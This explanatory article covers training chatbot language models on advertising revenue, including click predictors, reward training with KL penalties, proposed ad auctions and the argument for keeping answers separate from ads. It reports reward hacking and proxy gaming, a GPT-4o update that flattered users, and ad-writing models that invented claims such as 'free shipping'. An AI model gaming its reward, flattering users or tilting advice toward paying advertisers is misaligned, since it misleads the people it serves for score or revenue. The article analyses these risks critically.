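# Training Language Models to Maximise Advertising Revenue: Click Predictions, User-Satisfaction Proxies and the Risk of Misalignment

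## How chatbots earn from ads and how a model is trained on a reward

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that writes text by predicting one word fragment after another. Every reply uses computing time that the operator must pay for, and many users pay nothing. Advertising is one way to cover the expense. NYU Stern's *OpenAI’s New Business Model* (2026) reports that OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, announced on 16 January 2026 that it would test ads on its free and cheapest paid tiers in the United States. By the end of August, the ads were running in over 40 countries and earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

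A chatbot operator can sell advertising space around the replies, and can also train the language model itself to increase advertising revenue. Training then raises a score that grows with expected advertising income and, in most designs, falls when the reply gets worse for the reader. The model may pick up habits that users would object to if they understood where the habits came from. Assessing this risk requires some advertising arithmetic and a basic understanding of how training on a score changes a model.

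### Bids, clicks and expected revenue

Advertisers pay by the view, by the click or by the sale. ChatGPT's ads began in February 2026 at $60 per thousand views, and within ten weeks the price had fallen as low as $25, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click*. OpenAI then moved towards charging by the click and presented the new pricing to advertisers on 5 May in *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026).

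Under that pricing, each advertiser bids the most it will pay for one click. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, recommends starting at $3 to $5. The click-through rate (CTR) is the share of displayed ads that get a click. MAM's *Reklama v ChatGPT má první česká data. Nejlépe fungují produktové feedy* (2026), a Czech trade-press report on five advertisers' accounts, records 1,426 clicks from 180,000 showings, a CTR of 0.79%. The sample is small, but the article gives similar rates for the United States (0.73%) and Britain (0.74%). At 0.73%, a $3 bid is worth at most 2.2 cents per showing and a $5 bid about 3.7 cents.

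If a platform earns only when somebody clicks, an ad's expected revenue is its bid times the probability of a click, and the platform should give the space to the ad for which this is highest. The appendix to *MBCT* (2022), a paper on the accuracy of click predictions, sets out this rule. *On the Factory Floor* (Anil, Gadanho and colleagues, 2022), which describes the system that predicts clicks on Google's search ads, gives an example. A user searches for "yarn for sale", and the system estimates a click rate of 15.3% for one shop and 10.4% for another. The bids below are invented.

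| Ad | Bid per click | Predicted click rate | Expected revenue per showing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yarn shop 1 | $1.00 | 15.3% | 15.3 cents |
| Yarn shop 2 | $2.00 | 10.4% | 20.8 cents |

Shop 2 wins, although users are less likely to click on its ad. If the platform charges winners their full bid, it expects to earn 20.8 cents each time the ad appears. Many platforms instead use a second-price rule, and OpenAI describes ChatGPT's auction as second-price. In the usual version of this rule, the winner pays the smallest amount that would still have won, which here is 15.3 cents divided by 0.104, or about $1.47 a click.

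Suppose the system had wrongly put shop 1 at 21%. Shop 1 would win with a product of 21.0 cents, while its real worth per showing was still 15.3. So an error in the predicted rate can give the space to the wrong ad even when the system has correctly judged which ad users prefer. Anil and colleagues add that precision also matters because Google's system often shows no ad at all. To make that choice, it needs the actual worth of each ad, since a ranking alone doesn't establish whether the best ad is worth showing.

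### Fitting a click predictor

Bids come from advertisers, but the platform has to estimate the click rate itself. It uses a click predictor, a model that takes in the ad and its surroundings and returns a probability, often written pCTR. The data for it come from logs. For each ad that a user saw, the log holds a label *c*, equal to 1 if the user clicked and 0 otherwise. Engineers then adjust the predictor to make the cross-entropy loss as small as possible. For a single showing with predicted probability *p*, that loss is

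loss = −[ c · ln(*p*) + (1 − c) · ln(1 − *p*) ]

Only one half of the formula applies to each outcome. After a click, the loss is −ln(*p*), which is large if the predicted probability of a click was low. For a prediction of 10%, the loss is 2.30 if the user clicks and 0.11 if the user does not.

If users click on an ad in 10 out of 100 showings, predicting 10% every time gives an average loss of 0.325, while predicting 5% gives 0.346 and predicting 20% gives 0.362. The loss is lowest at the true rate, so training on it pushes predictions towards accurate probabilities, which an auction needs. This property is called calibration, and it means that about one in ten of all the showings predicted at 10% should end in a click.

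Google's version has billions of weights (adjustable numbers) and learned from more than 100 billion examples. It goes through the log once, in date order, because click behaviour keeps changing. Clicks are rare, so the engineers discard many of the showings that got no click and count the ones they keep more heavily, which keeps the predicted click rate unbiased.

The log covers only ads that won an auction, though, and the predictor helps decide which ads win. If the predictor rates an ad so low that it loses, nobody sees the ad, and no click can correct the mistake. *On Calibrated Predictions for Auction Selection Mechanisms* (McMahan and Muralidharan, 2012), a paper from Google, showed that certain forms of calibration are impossible under some auction rules, because each correction to the predictions changes which data come in next.

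The difficulty is worse when a language model writes the text around the ad. It can produce wordings that no user in the log has seen, so the predictor has to extrapolate. In *LLM-Auction*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a model at Alibaba to write ads into its answers, and to reduce this problem they refit their predictor on fresh feedback between rounds of training.

### Training on a reward

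Given a question, a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer and samples its reply from that distribution. Training on a reward changes these probabilities. The developers sample several answers to the same question, give each one a score (the reward), and adjust the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. They repeat this with the adjusted model, on many questions, until the results stop improving.

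Sometimes a program can supply the score, for instance by checking whether code passes its tests. Nobody can write a program that checks helpfulness this way, so developers collect human judgements, typically by asking people which of two replies is better. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, and it can score millions of answers that no person will read. Lambert, in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats this learned score as both the core of the method and its weak point.

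An operator who wants ad income can put a click predictor where the reward model stood. For an answer *y* containing some ads,

reward(*y*) = sum over ads of (bid × predicted click rate) − penalty(*y*)

The sum is the revenue term. The penalty term lowers the reward for something unwanted, such as crowding. In the yarn example, an answer that mentions only shop 2 earns $0.208. An answer that mentions both shops earns $0.361, if the second ad leaves the click rate of the first unchanged. Without a penalty, training favours the answer with two ads. A penalty of $0.20 for every ad after the first lowers that answer's reward to $0.161, so training favours the answer with one ad. Someone has to choose the size of the penalty, which determines which answer training favours.

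Left to run freely, the procedure drives the model towards whatever scores highest, which may be text that no longer reads like a sensible reply. The usual safeguard is a charge for drift. Developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before training, the reference model, and subtract a multiple β of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities π have moved from the reference probabilities π₀:

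average reward − β · Σ π(*y*) · ln( π(*y*) / π₀(*y*) )

The sum runs over all possible answers and is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. If the reference model gives two answers a 50% probability each and the trained model gives them 90% and 10%, the sum is 0.37.

The exact solution to this objective multiplies each answer's reference probability by e raised to the power (reward ÷ β), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the reference model writes the one-ad and two-ad yarn answers equally often and there is no penalty on ads, so that the second ad brings 0.153 in extra reward. The trained model should then write the two-ad answer 54% of the time with β at 1, 82% with β at 0.1, and 96% with β at 0.05. The KL penalty controls how far the model moves in the direction set by the reward.

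Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective by another route. It needs pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred (*w*) and one rejected (*l*), and minimises

loss = −ln σ( β · ln[π(*w*)/π₀(*w*)] − β · ln[π(*l*)/π₀(*l*)] )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Before training both ratios equal 1 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the chance of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. With β at 1 the loss drops to 0.22, and little pressure remains. With β at 0.1 it drops only to 0.63, so the model keeps moving. People can choose the pairs, but a reward formula can do it too. Zhao and colleagues drew five answers per question, took the one with the highest reward as preferred, and rejected those that trailed it by more than a set margin.

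### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measurable substitute for a goal that nobody can measure directly. Human ratings are a proxy for helpfulness, and a reward model's score is a proxy for the ratings. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Lambert also gives the popular version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

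In reward training, the law typically appears as a reward that climbs steadily while the quality that the developers care about rises for a time, peaks and then declines. Lambert separates this from overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. An over-optimised model also scores well on new examples, but the score is a flawed measure of quality. His examples include long, confident replies that score well without helping anyone, and models that repeat rare fragments of text because a quirk of the reward model gives them points. He thinks training on a learned reward can never fully solve the problem. Proxy gaming is the general name for raising the measured quantity without raising what it was meant to measure.

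An advertising reward contains at least two proxies. Predicted clicks stand in for real clicks, which in turn stand in for income and often for the user's benefit. Anil and colleagues remark that ad clicks often serve as the main signal of how useful ads are to users. Better data and a better predictor can bring predicted clicks closer to real ones, but they don't make clicks a better measure of benefit. A model trained against a perfect click predictor would become very good at getting clicks, including the ones people regret.

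### A click the user regrets

Suppose a man asks a chatbot why his bedroom smells of damp. The reply talks about air quality and suggests an air purifier, which he clicks on and buys. Three weeks later, a plumber finds a leaking pipe behind the wall. A woman with hay fever clicks on the same purifier, buys it and sleeps better. The log records a 1 for each click, so the cross-entropy loss does not distinguish the two cases.

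They differ in reflective endorsement, the approval a user would give knowing how the answer was produced and what it led to. The man would presumably not approve if he learned that training had favoured replies that end by suggesting a purifier over replies that tell him to look for a leak. Engagement-driven misalignment is behaviour that raises clicks, use or sales but that users would reject on reflection.

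The man could regret buying the purifier without objecting to the reply, for example if the advice had been sound but the purifier had later broken down. He might also have rated the reply highly if the plumber had never come, so a high rating doesn't show that he would endorse the reply on reflection. Ratings, return visits and other stand-ins for benefit (satisfaction proxies) reflect how people feel given what they know at the time, and people often like being agreed with. Lambert gives the example of an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model, after which the chatbot endorsed users' grandest claims about themselves. He notes that preference data can reinforce such flattery when it gives too much weight to supportive replies. Reflective endorsement is hard to observe, so experiments have to use something easier to measure.

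### Three kinds of advertising model

Talk of "AI advertising" runs together three arrangements, and evidence about one of them may not transfer to another.

A language model can write ad copy by turning a product page into a headline or slogan, which then appears in an ordinary ad slot. Murakami, Hoshino and Zhang (2023), in *Natural Language Generation for Advertising*, reviewed 24 papers and found that all but three had an author from industry. They credit Hughes and colleagues with pioneering the use of a click predictor as the training reward in 2019. They also report that Wang and colleagues (2021) had to add a term to their reward to stop the model from inventing attractive phrases such as "free shipping", and that unfaithful claims rose significantly without the term. Advertisers can now get such tools from the platforms themselves, as OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced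 in September 2026. Experiments that train models to win clicks or sales and then look for false claims mostly concern ad copy and sales pitches of this kind.

A separate system can also choose which ads to show beside a chatbot's answer. OpenAI says ChatGPT's ads work this way, with a separate language model picking the ad, according to Osmundson's (2026) *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* and AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You*. The model that writes the answer need not receive any information about the ads. The click rates near 0.75% come from this arrangement, as does most of what companies have learned about how many ads people tolerate, because search engines and other services placed ads beside content long before chatbots existed.

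The answering model can also write ads into the reply itself, which is called native advertising. This arrangement has the least evidence behind it. Zhao and colleagues, who built a system of this kind, note that no public logs of such replies exist, and they used a second language model to simulate users. The simulated users clicked on 44% of the ads that the model inserted before any training, about sixty times the rate advertisers see in ChatGPT. Comparisons between methods within the simulation may still hold, but its revenue figures should not be read as forecasts.

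Readers may take a false claim in a chatbot's answer as advice, whereas the label on an ad gives them a reason to doubt the same claim.

### Three views

Zhao and colleagues argue that one reward can combine advertising income and the user's experience if the designer weighs the two properly. OpenAI's stated policy is that ads may fund an assistant as long as they do not influence its answers, a principle described as "answer independence" in AdExchanger's *In OpenAI’s Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third*. Others hold that advertising should not fund an assistant at all. Perplexity and Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, have positioned their products this way, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested something similar in 2024 when he described the mixture of ads and AI as "uniquely unsettling".

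## The view that ad revenue and user experience can share one reward

An operator that shows ads accepts some harm to the reader's experience in return for income. The engineers and economists who design advertising auctions argue that it should put a number on that harm. Suppose a platform allows at most two ads per answer, and regularly shows a second ad that earns 2 cents but rejects a third that would earn 30. This rule implies that the second ad does less than 2 cents' worth of harm and the third more than 30 cents' worth. The platform acts on these figures every day, even if nobody at the company believes them. A penalty term puts the same judgement into a formula, which staff can inspect and correct.

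Yun, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions*, call the problem a trilemma because advertisers, the platform and readers all have a stake in the same text. Han and Dai (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising*, trace irrelevant ads in generated answers to formulas that count only what advertisers gain. Such a formula gives no reason to leave an ad out. If they are right, an answer crowded with ads is the correct result of optimising an incomplete formula, and the remedy is to add what the formula omits.

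Zhao and colleagues reason the same way when they suggest that later versions of their reward could add terms for things such as the accuracy of an ad's claims, disclosure and long-term trust. The most attractive feature of this approach is that anyone can propose a term for a harm, provided somebody can measure the harm.

### Choosing the ads before or after the answer

A platform could hold the auction first and then tell the model which ads to work into its reply. Zhao and colleagues reject this because the platform has to fix the number of ads, or their places, before any text exists. For example, it might sell three places in an answer about a hiking route that turns out to have a natural place for only one shoe ad.

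Ads also take clicks from each other. A reader who has just clicked on an ad for boots is unlikely to click on another, so an ad's value depends on the ads around it, and an auction that scores each ad alone misjudges their total value. Economists call these effects externalities. Wording has externalities too. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Token-Level Advertising* that wording early in an answer can make a later brand mention fit or seem out of place.

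A fixed number of ads causes problems even if the platform sells places within a finished text. The auction in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) must insert exactly *K* ads, a number the platform sets in advance. If *K* is 2 and only one ad suits the text, the reader still gets two.

The platform could instead sell advertising after the answers are written. In MOSAIC, a design by Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, the model writes several complete answers, and the platform scores each by its total value to the advertisers and picks one by a weighted lottery. Because the platform scores finished texts, it can take account of wording and of the effects that ads have on each other. But writing ten candidates costs ten times as much as writing one, and the ads are meant to cover the cost of computing. Zhao and colleagues think this limits the method's use in a service that handles many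 requests at once.

### A map of the alternatives

Other researchers have looked for ways round this choice. Their designs differ mainly in what the advertiser buys.

In a token auction, an advertiser buys influence over each word fragment (token) as the model writes. Dütting and colleagues proposed the first version in 2024, and Han and Dai object that controlling individual tokens does not guarantee a coherent text. Liu, Zhang and colleagues try to fix this with LAMA, which gives each candidate advertiser its own version of the model, tilted towards answers that suit it. For each token, the platform picks an advertiser at random according to the current odds, and that advertiser's version writes the token. The platform then updates the odds. If a hotel chain's version would write that token far more often than an airline's, the odds shift towards the hotel chain. When the answer is complete,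 the platform draws a winner from the final odds, and the winner pays and gets the link.

LAMA maximises the winner's value minus a KL penalty. Liu, Zhang and colleagues prove that the resulting total falls short of the best possible one by at most β times the natural logarithm of the number of advertisers, or about 1.1β for three. In simulations with three advertisers on each of three topics, LAMA earned 0.83 per answer, compared with 0.75 for the best rival. It also matched the best rival's score for answer quality, 66.5 out of 100.

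A high quality score of this kind can't establish that ads left the answer unharmed. Answers that came straight from the reference model, with no advertiser's influence on the text, scored only 53 to 54, while most answers with ads written into them scored about 66. The score combines relevance and fluency with the naturalness and factual accuracy of the ad, so a text without an ad presumably loses marks for not having one. The same doubt applies to *AdSteer* (2026), a method that adjusts the model's scores for the next fragment during writing and doesn't require retraining the model. It outperformed its rivals on GEM-Bench, the benchmark from which LAMA's quality score comes, and the paper concludes that sponsored content and response quality "no longer trade off against each other".

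Retrieval-based auctions work on the model's sources. Many chatbots fetch documents and write with these in view, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Hajiaghayi and colleagues' RAG-Auction put ads among the documents and let bids affect which one shaped each passage. All of the documents were ads, so every passage leaned on some sponsor. Han and Dai add an ordinary, unsponsored source to the pool and calculate the lowest bid at which an ad improves the total:

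minimum bid = value of the unsponsored source ÷ relevance of the ad

Suppose the platform values the unsponsored source at $0.60. An ad with a relevance of 0.3 then needs a bid of $2, and an ad with a relevance of 0.05 needs $12. The rule screens out most irrelevant ads, and in Han and Dai's tests its answers stayed closer to their ad-free versions than RAG-Auction's did. But it sets no minimum relevance, so an ad with a relevance of 0.01 still gets in with a bid of $60, as expected of any design that puts a finite dollar value on every harm.

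Yun and colleagues describe a way to sell advertisers influence over a language model's internal units, often called neurons, whose activity affects the choice of the next word. To find the units tied to a brand, the researchers write several fill-in-the-blank sentences that the brand name completes. They estimate how much each unit raises the probability of that name, then subtract its average effect for rival brands. An advertiser buys a number of these units, which the platform amplifies while the model writes, and buying more units makes the brand more prominent.

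Boosting the units of several brands at once can wreck the output, so the researchers rescale the activity to its original overall strength after each boost. The formula that sets the prices adds revenue to a weighted answer-quality score from a language model. An ad label would be hard to place in such an answer, since the boost affects all of the text.

Finally, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful by Omission*, start from a finished answer and sell ad places in it. They focus on the risk, shared by all of these auctions, that an advertiser can raise its bid and get fewer clicks.

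In an invented example, an answer about running shoes compares shoe models and then adds a note on delivery. Readers scan from the top and stop at their first click. The click rates are for readers who reach the ad.

| | In the first passage | In the second passage |
|---|---|---|
| Brand A | 50% | 60% |
| Brand B | 40% | 50% |

Suppose the auction picks the order with the highest sum of bid times click rate, ignoring the readers lost to earlier clicks. With bids of $1 from A and $2 from B, it puts A first, for a total of $1.50 against $1.40, and half of the readers click on A. Now A raises its bid to $3. The totals become $2.50 with A first and $2.60 with B first, so A moves to the second passage. Only the 60% of readers who did not click on B get that far, and 60% of those click on A, so tripling its bid cuts the share of readers who click on A from 50% to 36%.

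An advertiser that notices this will bid low on purpose. The platform can then no longer infer from bids what a click is worth, so it cannot weigh that value against user experience.

Liu, Liang and colleagues propose click thinning, which leaves out ads at random, early ads more often than late ones. With the right odds, each ad's chance of a click is its own click rate divided by one plus the sum of all the click rates, regardless of its position. In the example, 25% of readers click on A at the low bid and 30% at the high one, so bidding higher now wins it more clicks. The platform loses clicks overall, and in the arrangement with B first, the share of readers who click on any ad falls from 76% to 50%. Advertisers still get at least half the value of the best possible arrangement, and between 89% and 96% on average in synthetic tests with several ads. The objective leaves out answer quality,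 so the guarantee protects only advertisers.

### How LLM-Auction works

Zhao and colleagues' LLM-Auction is designed to take the finished text into account while running the model only once. It moves the auction into training. The answering model receives the question, a profile of the user and a list of candidate ads with their bids, and it writes a reply that includes some of the ads or none, without a separate program to pick them. The outcome of the auction is the probability that the model gives to each possible reply.

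Training tries to maximise

sum over ads of (value of a click × CTR) + λ · *U* − β · KL(trained model, original model)

The first part is what advertisers gain. *U*, the user-experience term, is zero or negative and penalises too many ads and formatting errors, and λ sets its weight. The last part is the KL penalty. *U* covers much less than "user experience" suggests, since it doesn't score whether the reply answers the question. Only the KL penalty protects the text outside the ads.

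The reward uses bids in place of the value of a click and predicted clicks in place of the CTR, and its penalty term is λ · *U*. Bids in the experiment run from 1 to 100. An extra ad with a bid of 30 and a predicted CTR of 50% adds 15 points to the revenue term, so training favours it only if the penalty grows by less than 15 points. With a bid of 90, the same ad adds 45 points, and training favours it as long as the penalty grows by less than 45.

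Each round of training has two steps. First the researchers freeze the answering model, have it write ten replies to every question, collect clicks on the ads and refit the click predictor to those clicks. The predictor takes the whole reply as input, and revenue fell by more than half when the researchers withheld the reply. Then they freeze the predictor and train the answering model by direct preference optimisation on replies ranked by the reward. They draw new random bids in every round so that the model cannot memorise which advertisers pay well. The updated model writes the replies for the next refit.

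This loop weakens the KL penalty. The objective measures drift from the original model, but the training loss compares each round's model only with the previous round's. Small changes can therefore add up over several rounds to a large change from the original model, and no term in the loss penalises that total drift.

At serving time, the method needs one model run per reply regardless of how many ads compete, although a longer list of ads makes the prompt longer. A round of training the answering model took about two hours on 32 processors. *PILA* (2026) objects that the platform must be able to retrain the model, while many companies only rent access to one.

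Advertisers pay their own bid for each click (the first-price rule). Auction theory has a payment rule that would make honest bidding optimal for profit-seeking advertisers, but the platform would have to calculate what each of them would have received at every lower bid. With 100 ads, that would take 101 sums over all possible replies for every question.

The first-price rule does work for advertisers who want as many clicks as possible at a set return. Suppose a click is worth $10 to a shop that wants at least $2 of value for each $1 it spends. The shop can pay at most $5 per click, and it should bid exactly that. A higher bid would push its return below the target, and a lower one cannot bring more clicks. This reasoning fails if a lower bid can bring more clicks, as it did for shoe brand A.

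Zhao and colleagues prove that raising an advertiser's bid cannot lower its CTR if the model maximises their objective exactly. For any one advertiser, the objective is its bid times its CTR, plus a remainder that does not depend on its bid. Suppose one reply gives the advertiser a CTR of 10% with a remainder of 5, and another gives it 20% with a remainder of 3. The first reply scores higher at a bid of 10 (6 against 5), and the second scores higher at a bid of 30 (9 against 8). Raising the bid increases only the weight on that advertiser's CTR, so it can only shift the choice towards replies that bring it more clicks.

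A trained model only approximates that optimum, so the researchers checked whether clicks on an ad rose with its bid. Before training, the two showed no meaningful connection. After three rounds, higher bids consistently brought more clicks. For a single test question, the researchers raised one ad's bid step by step from 1 to 100 and sampled 200 replies at each bid. Clicks rose gradually, without the sudden jumps of an auction for fixed slots. This reassures advertisers, but it also means that the advice readers get on the same question changes with the bids.

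Advertisers who maximise profit will still bid less than a click is worth to them, since paying full value leaves them nothing. Zhao and colleagues derive how much less:

bid = value − β · *A* / *V*

Here *A* is the CTR that the advertiser expects and *V* is the variance of its CTR across possible replies. With a value of 10, a CTR of 0.2, a variance of 0.04 and β at 0.5, the advertiser bids 7.5. If β drops to 0.1 and the other numbers stay the same, it bids 9.5. Bids affect the text more when the KL penalty is weaker, so it is worth bidding more. Other things equal, the platform therefore earns more by weakening the one term that protects the rest of the answer.

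### What training changed

For their simulation, Zhao and colleagues created 3,000 synthetic user profiles and had a language model write five questions for each, 12,000 for training and 3,000 for testing. The 100 candidate ads were real ads from an online retailer. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, wrote the replies. Another copy of it played the user, reading each reply alongside the profile and marking the ads that user would click.

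| Method | Revenue per question | Ads per reply | CTR | Clicks per reply | Revenue per click |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 70.37 | 4.42 | 0.44 | 1.96 | 36 |
| RAG-Auction | 82.15 | 2.98 | 0.44 | 1.31 | 63 |
| MOSAIC | 106.56 | 3.33 | 0.55 | 1.85 | 58 |
| LLM-Auction | 170.86 | 2.44 | 0.76 | 1.86 | 92 |

Clicks per reply is the product of the two columns before it, and the untrained model's revenue per click is its revenue divided by its clicks. Revenue is in the same arbitrary units as the bids.

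Training on advertising revenue cut the number of ads per reply by 45%, from 4.42 to 2.44, even though the untrained model's prompt already included a warning that more ads make the experience worse. Revenue rose to 2.4 times the untrained level, 60% above MOSAIC's. This is the best evidence for the view that ad revenue and user experience can share one reward, because it contradicts the simplest fear about the method, that rewarding ad revenue must fill answers with ads.

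The last two columns show that the trained model's revenue gain over the untrained one came entirely from the price of the clicks, which rose from about 36 to 92 on a scale that ends at 100. The trained model got slightly fewer clicks per reply, 1.86 against 1.96, but the ads people clicked belonged to advertisers who bid much more. Zhao and colleagues interpret the higher CTR as a sign of better relevance and smoother placement, which may be partly right.

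The gain over the untrained model may also be overstated. If the test bids were spread evenly from 1 to 100, a model that ignored them would earn about 50 per click, but the untrained model earned 36. At 50 per click, the untrained model's revenue would be close to 99, and training would have raised it by about 73%. The untrained result is noisy, with a standard deviation of 19 across ten sets of replies.

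A reader might still prefer the trained model, which left about 0.6 unclicked ads in each reply, compared with about 2.5 for the untrained one. If a click means that the ad was welcome, readers saw far less clutter and lost almost nothing they wanted. The argument depends mostly on that assumption, which cannot be tested with click logs.

Another weakness in the comparison with rivals is that Zhao and colleagues recalculated the results of RAG-Auction and MOSAIC under first-price payment with fixed bids, instead of using each method's own payment rules. This isolates how well each method picks ads. In a live market, advertisers would adjust their bids to the payment rules, and the differences in revenue could grow or shrink.

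### How far to trust the simulated clicks

The model's restraint in showing ads came partly from the instructions to the simulated user. Zhao and colleagues told it to click on nothing if the reply was flooded with ads or contained a lot of irrelevant text about them, and to click on at most one of several competing ads. Crowded replies therefore earned few clicks or none. Because the predictor learned from these clicks, crowding lowered the reward through the revenue term as well as the penalty. The drop from 4.42 ads to 2.44 is good evidence that training finds the right number of ads when crowding reduces clicks, but it doesn't show whether crowding reduces clicks among real readers. An annoyed reader might still click on the one useful ad and leave the service a month later. That click would be logged as a success, and only the penalty term would limit the number of ads.

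To check the simulator, three in-house annotators read 200 replies containing 703 ads and judged whether the user would click each ad. The simulated user matched the majority judgment on 75.3% of the ads. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was a moderate 0.49, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. A much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 79.9% and a kappa of 0.54, so a better simulator would have helped only a little.

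The two figures also imply that the annotators marked at least a fifth of the ads as clicks. Ads beside ChatGPT's answers have a CTR of under 1%. Ads inside the text may do better, but people who imagine what a user would do still seem to predict far more clicks than users make. The check therefore compares two sets of guesses about what users would click.

Turner-Smith, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Pricing Advertisements in AI-Generated Responses*, are more pessimistic about the whole approach. They cite earlier work in which people rated how likely they were to click on ads in generated answers, and disagreed so widely that the most robust predictor of the ratings ignored the ads. Zhao and colleagues' annotators, by contrast, were unanimous on 95.3% of ads. This is probably because they gave a yes or no on behalf of a described user, while the earlier raters used a five-point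 scale.

In preliminary tests by Turner-Smith and colleagues, giving a language model a personality description of the reader it was simulating changed its prose but hardly changed its scores, which mostly followed how well the text was written. If the same is true of Zhao and colleagues' simulated user, some of the rise in CTR reflects smoother writing around the ads. Turner-Smith and colleagues built a replacement that scores separate features of an ad and then weights them for 30 personalities. It responded correctly to changes in relevance 79% of the time, against 60–67% for leading chat models. Its labels still come from a language model, and no real clicks were used at any point.

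Zhao and colleagues varied the simulator by using a larger Qwen model as the user, and revenue rose from 51.6 before training to 153.0 after. That test used a variant that trains directly on the simulated clicks, without a predictor, so it gives little evidence about a predictor's mistakes. They describe the whole environment as a sandbox and expect a platform to replace it with logs of real clicks.

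*Marrying Pricing and Advertising with LLMs* (Barro, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) gives reason for caution about revenue gains in simulation. The researchers trained a model to write product ads, with revenue minus a KL penalty as the reward, and tested it in four simulated markets. Revenue rose by 5% to 6% in three of them and by 56% in the fourth. The whole 56% gain came from the model using one rewarded feature of the text more often, and the researchers had written that feature's effect on buyers into the market themselves.

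The gain in clicks was smaller with real customers than in LLM-Auction's simulation, where CTR rose by 72%. Barro and colleagues cite a ten-week trial by Jiang and colleagues (2025) with nearly 35,000 advertisers, in which a model trained on past ad performance wrote ads with a CTR 6.7% higher than those written by a model trained only to imitate. The trial supports the claim that this kind of training raises real clicks. But it tested ad copy, which readers see as advertising, so it doesn't show how the training would affect an assistant's advice.

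Better click data would not determine how much weight the formula should give the reader. Zhao and colleagues set this weight, λ, to 1 by hand. Yun and colleagues have a similar weight, and Han and Dai's minimum bid depends on a value for unsponsored text that the platform has to supply. The argument for a single reward was that the operator should state the trade-off, choose the weights and then optimise. These designs make the trade-off explicit and optimise it well, at least in simulation, but the reader's weight is still the researchers' guess. A platform could try to estimate it from the number of users who leave after seeing more ads, or from what people pay for an ad-free version.

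## The view that the answering model should be kept apart from advertising

An operator can avoid guessing how much weight to give the reader's interests by keeping the answering model separate from advertising. The model sees no ads or bids when it writes, and no part of its training signal depends on ad income. Another system picks the ads and places them next to the finished answer.

The case for separation is that training on a reward can favour one answer over another only if their scores differ. In the yarn example, only the extra revenue from the second ad pushed the model towards the two-ad answer. Without revenue in the reward, training doesn't push the model towards either of two equally helpful answers. The model may still favour a brand, perhaps because it learned from web pages that favoured it, but this preference doesn't grow with the brand's bid.

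Separation also limits the damage from a bad click prediction. In LLM-Auction, if the predictor overrates a sponsored phrase, training pushes the answering model to write that phrase. In a separated system, the same mistake puts a poor ad under the answer but doesn't change the answer itself. The man with the damp bedroom might still see an ad for an air purifier and buy one, but training would not have rewarded the model for leaving the leaking pipe out of its advice.

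The rule is also easier to check than a weight. An engineer inside the company can trace whether any of the training data depends on ad income, but no inspection can establish that setting λ to 1 treats readers fairly.

The operator gives up some income by keeping the answering model apart from advertising. Zhao and colleagues' model raised its revenue by changing what it wrote, whereas a separated system can only advertise where an answer happens to offer an opening.

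### OpenAI's principles and its ad system

OpenAI promised to keep ChatGPT's answers separate from advertising when it first announced its ads. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) sets out five principles. Advertising must serve the company's mission, ads must not influence answers, and conversations must stay private from advertisers. Users must control how OpenAI uses their data and always be able to pay for a version without ads. In the last principle, OpenAI says "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" and ranks trust and user experience above revenue. OpenAI also barred ads near the topics of health, mental health and politics during the test, and from accounts it believes belong to minors.

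The principle about answers covers both parts of keeping the model separate from advertising. "Ads do not influence the answers" is mostly a claim about what the model sees, and "Answers are optimized based on what's most helpful to you" is a claim about how it is trained. Outsiders can gather some evidence on the first claim by monitoring what ChatGPT sends to a phone, but that traffic doesn't show how OpenAI trained the model.

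Two OpenAI engineers, Ritendra Datta and Karthik Gopalratnam, described the ad system in a post of 21 October 2026. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*, a language model called the orchestrator reads the conversation and writes search queries for ads. If a user asks about a two-day trip to Yosemite and then about a shoe brand's new lines, the query might be "shoes appropriate for hiking trip". The system fetches matching ads, filters and scores them, and enters the best in an auction. Sometimes it returns no ad, which the engineers call "an ordinary, successful outcome".

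Osmundson reports that the ad system runs on its own code and that the ad never delays the answer. *How ChatGPT serves ads. Here's the full attribution loop*, an outside analysis of ChatGPT's traffic, fits this account. The ad travelled in the same data stream as the answer, while the model was still writing, but as a separate object with its own fields for the advertiser, title, image and link. Another field, named "preamble", was empty in the published example. Osmundson reports that the ads system can write an introduction to the ad, so an advertising model already writes some of the text that ChatGPT's users see, though outside the answer.

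OpenAI says its second-price auction also weights ads by relevance to "maximize both advertiser and user value", but it gives no formula. If the weight multiplies the bid, a $5 bid with a relevance of 0.4 scores 2.0 and loses to a $3 bid with a relevance of 0.8, which scores 2.4. Under the second-price rule, the winner pays $2.50.

Asad Awan, who leads product and engineering for OpenAI's ads, told AdExchanger that a small advertiser can beat a richer one this way, for instance by selling shoes for people whose feet are different sizes. The orchestrator is trained to check whether an ad has value for the user before it considers what the ad is worth to the advertiser.

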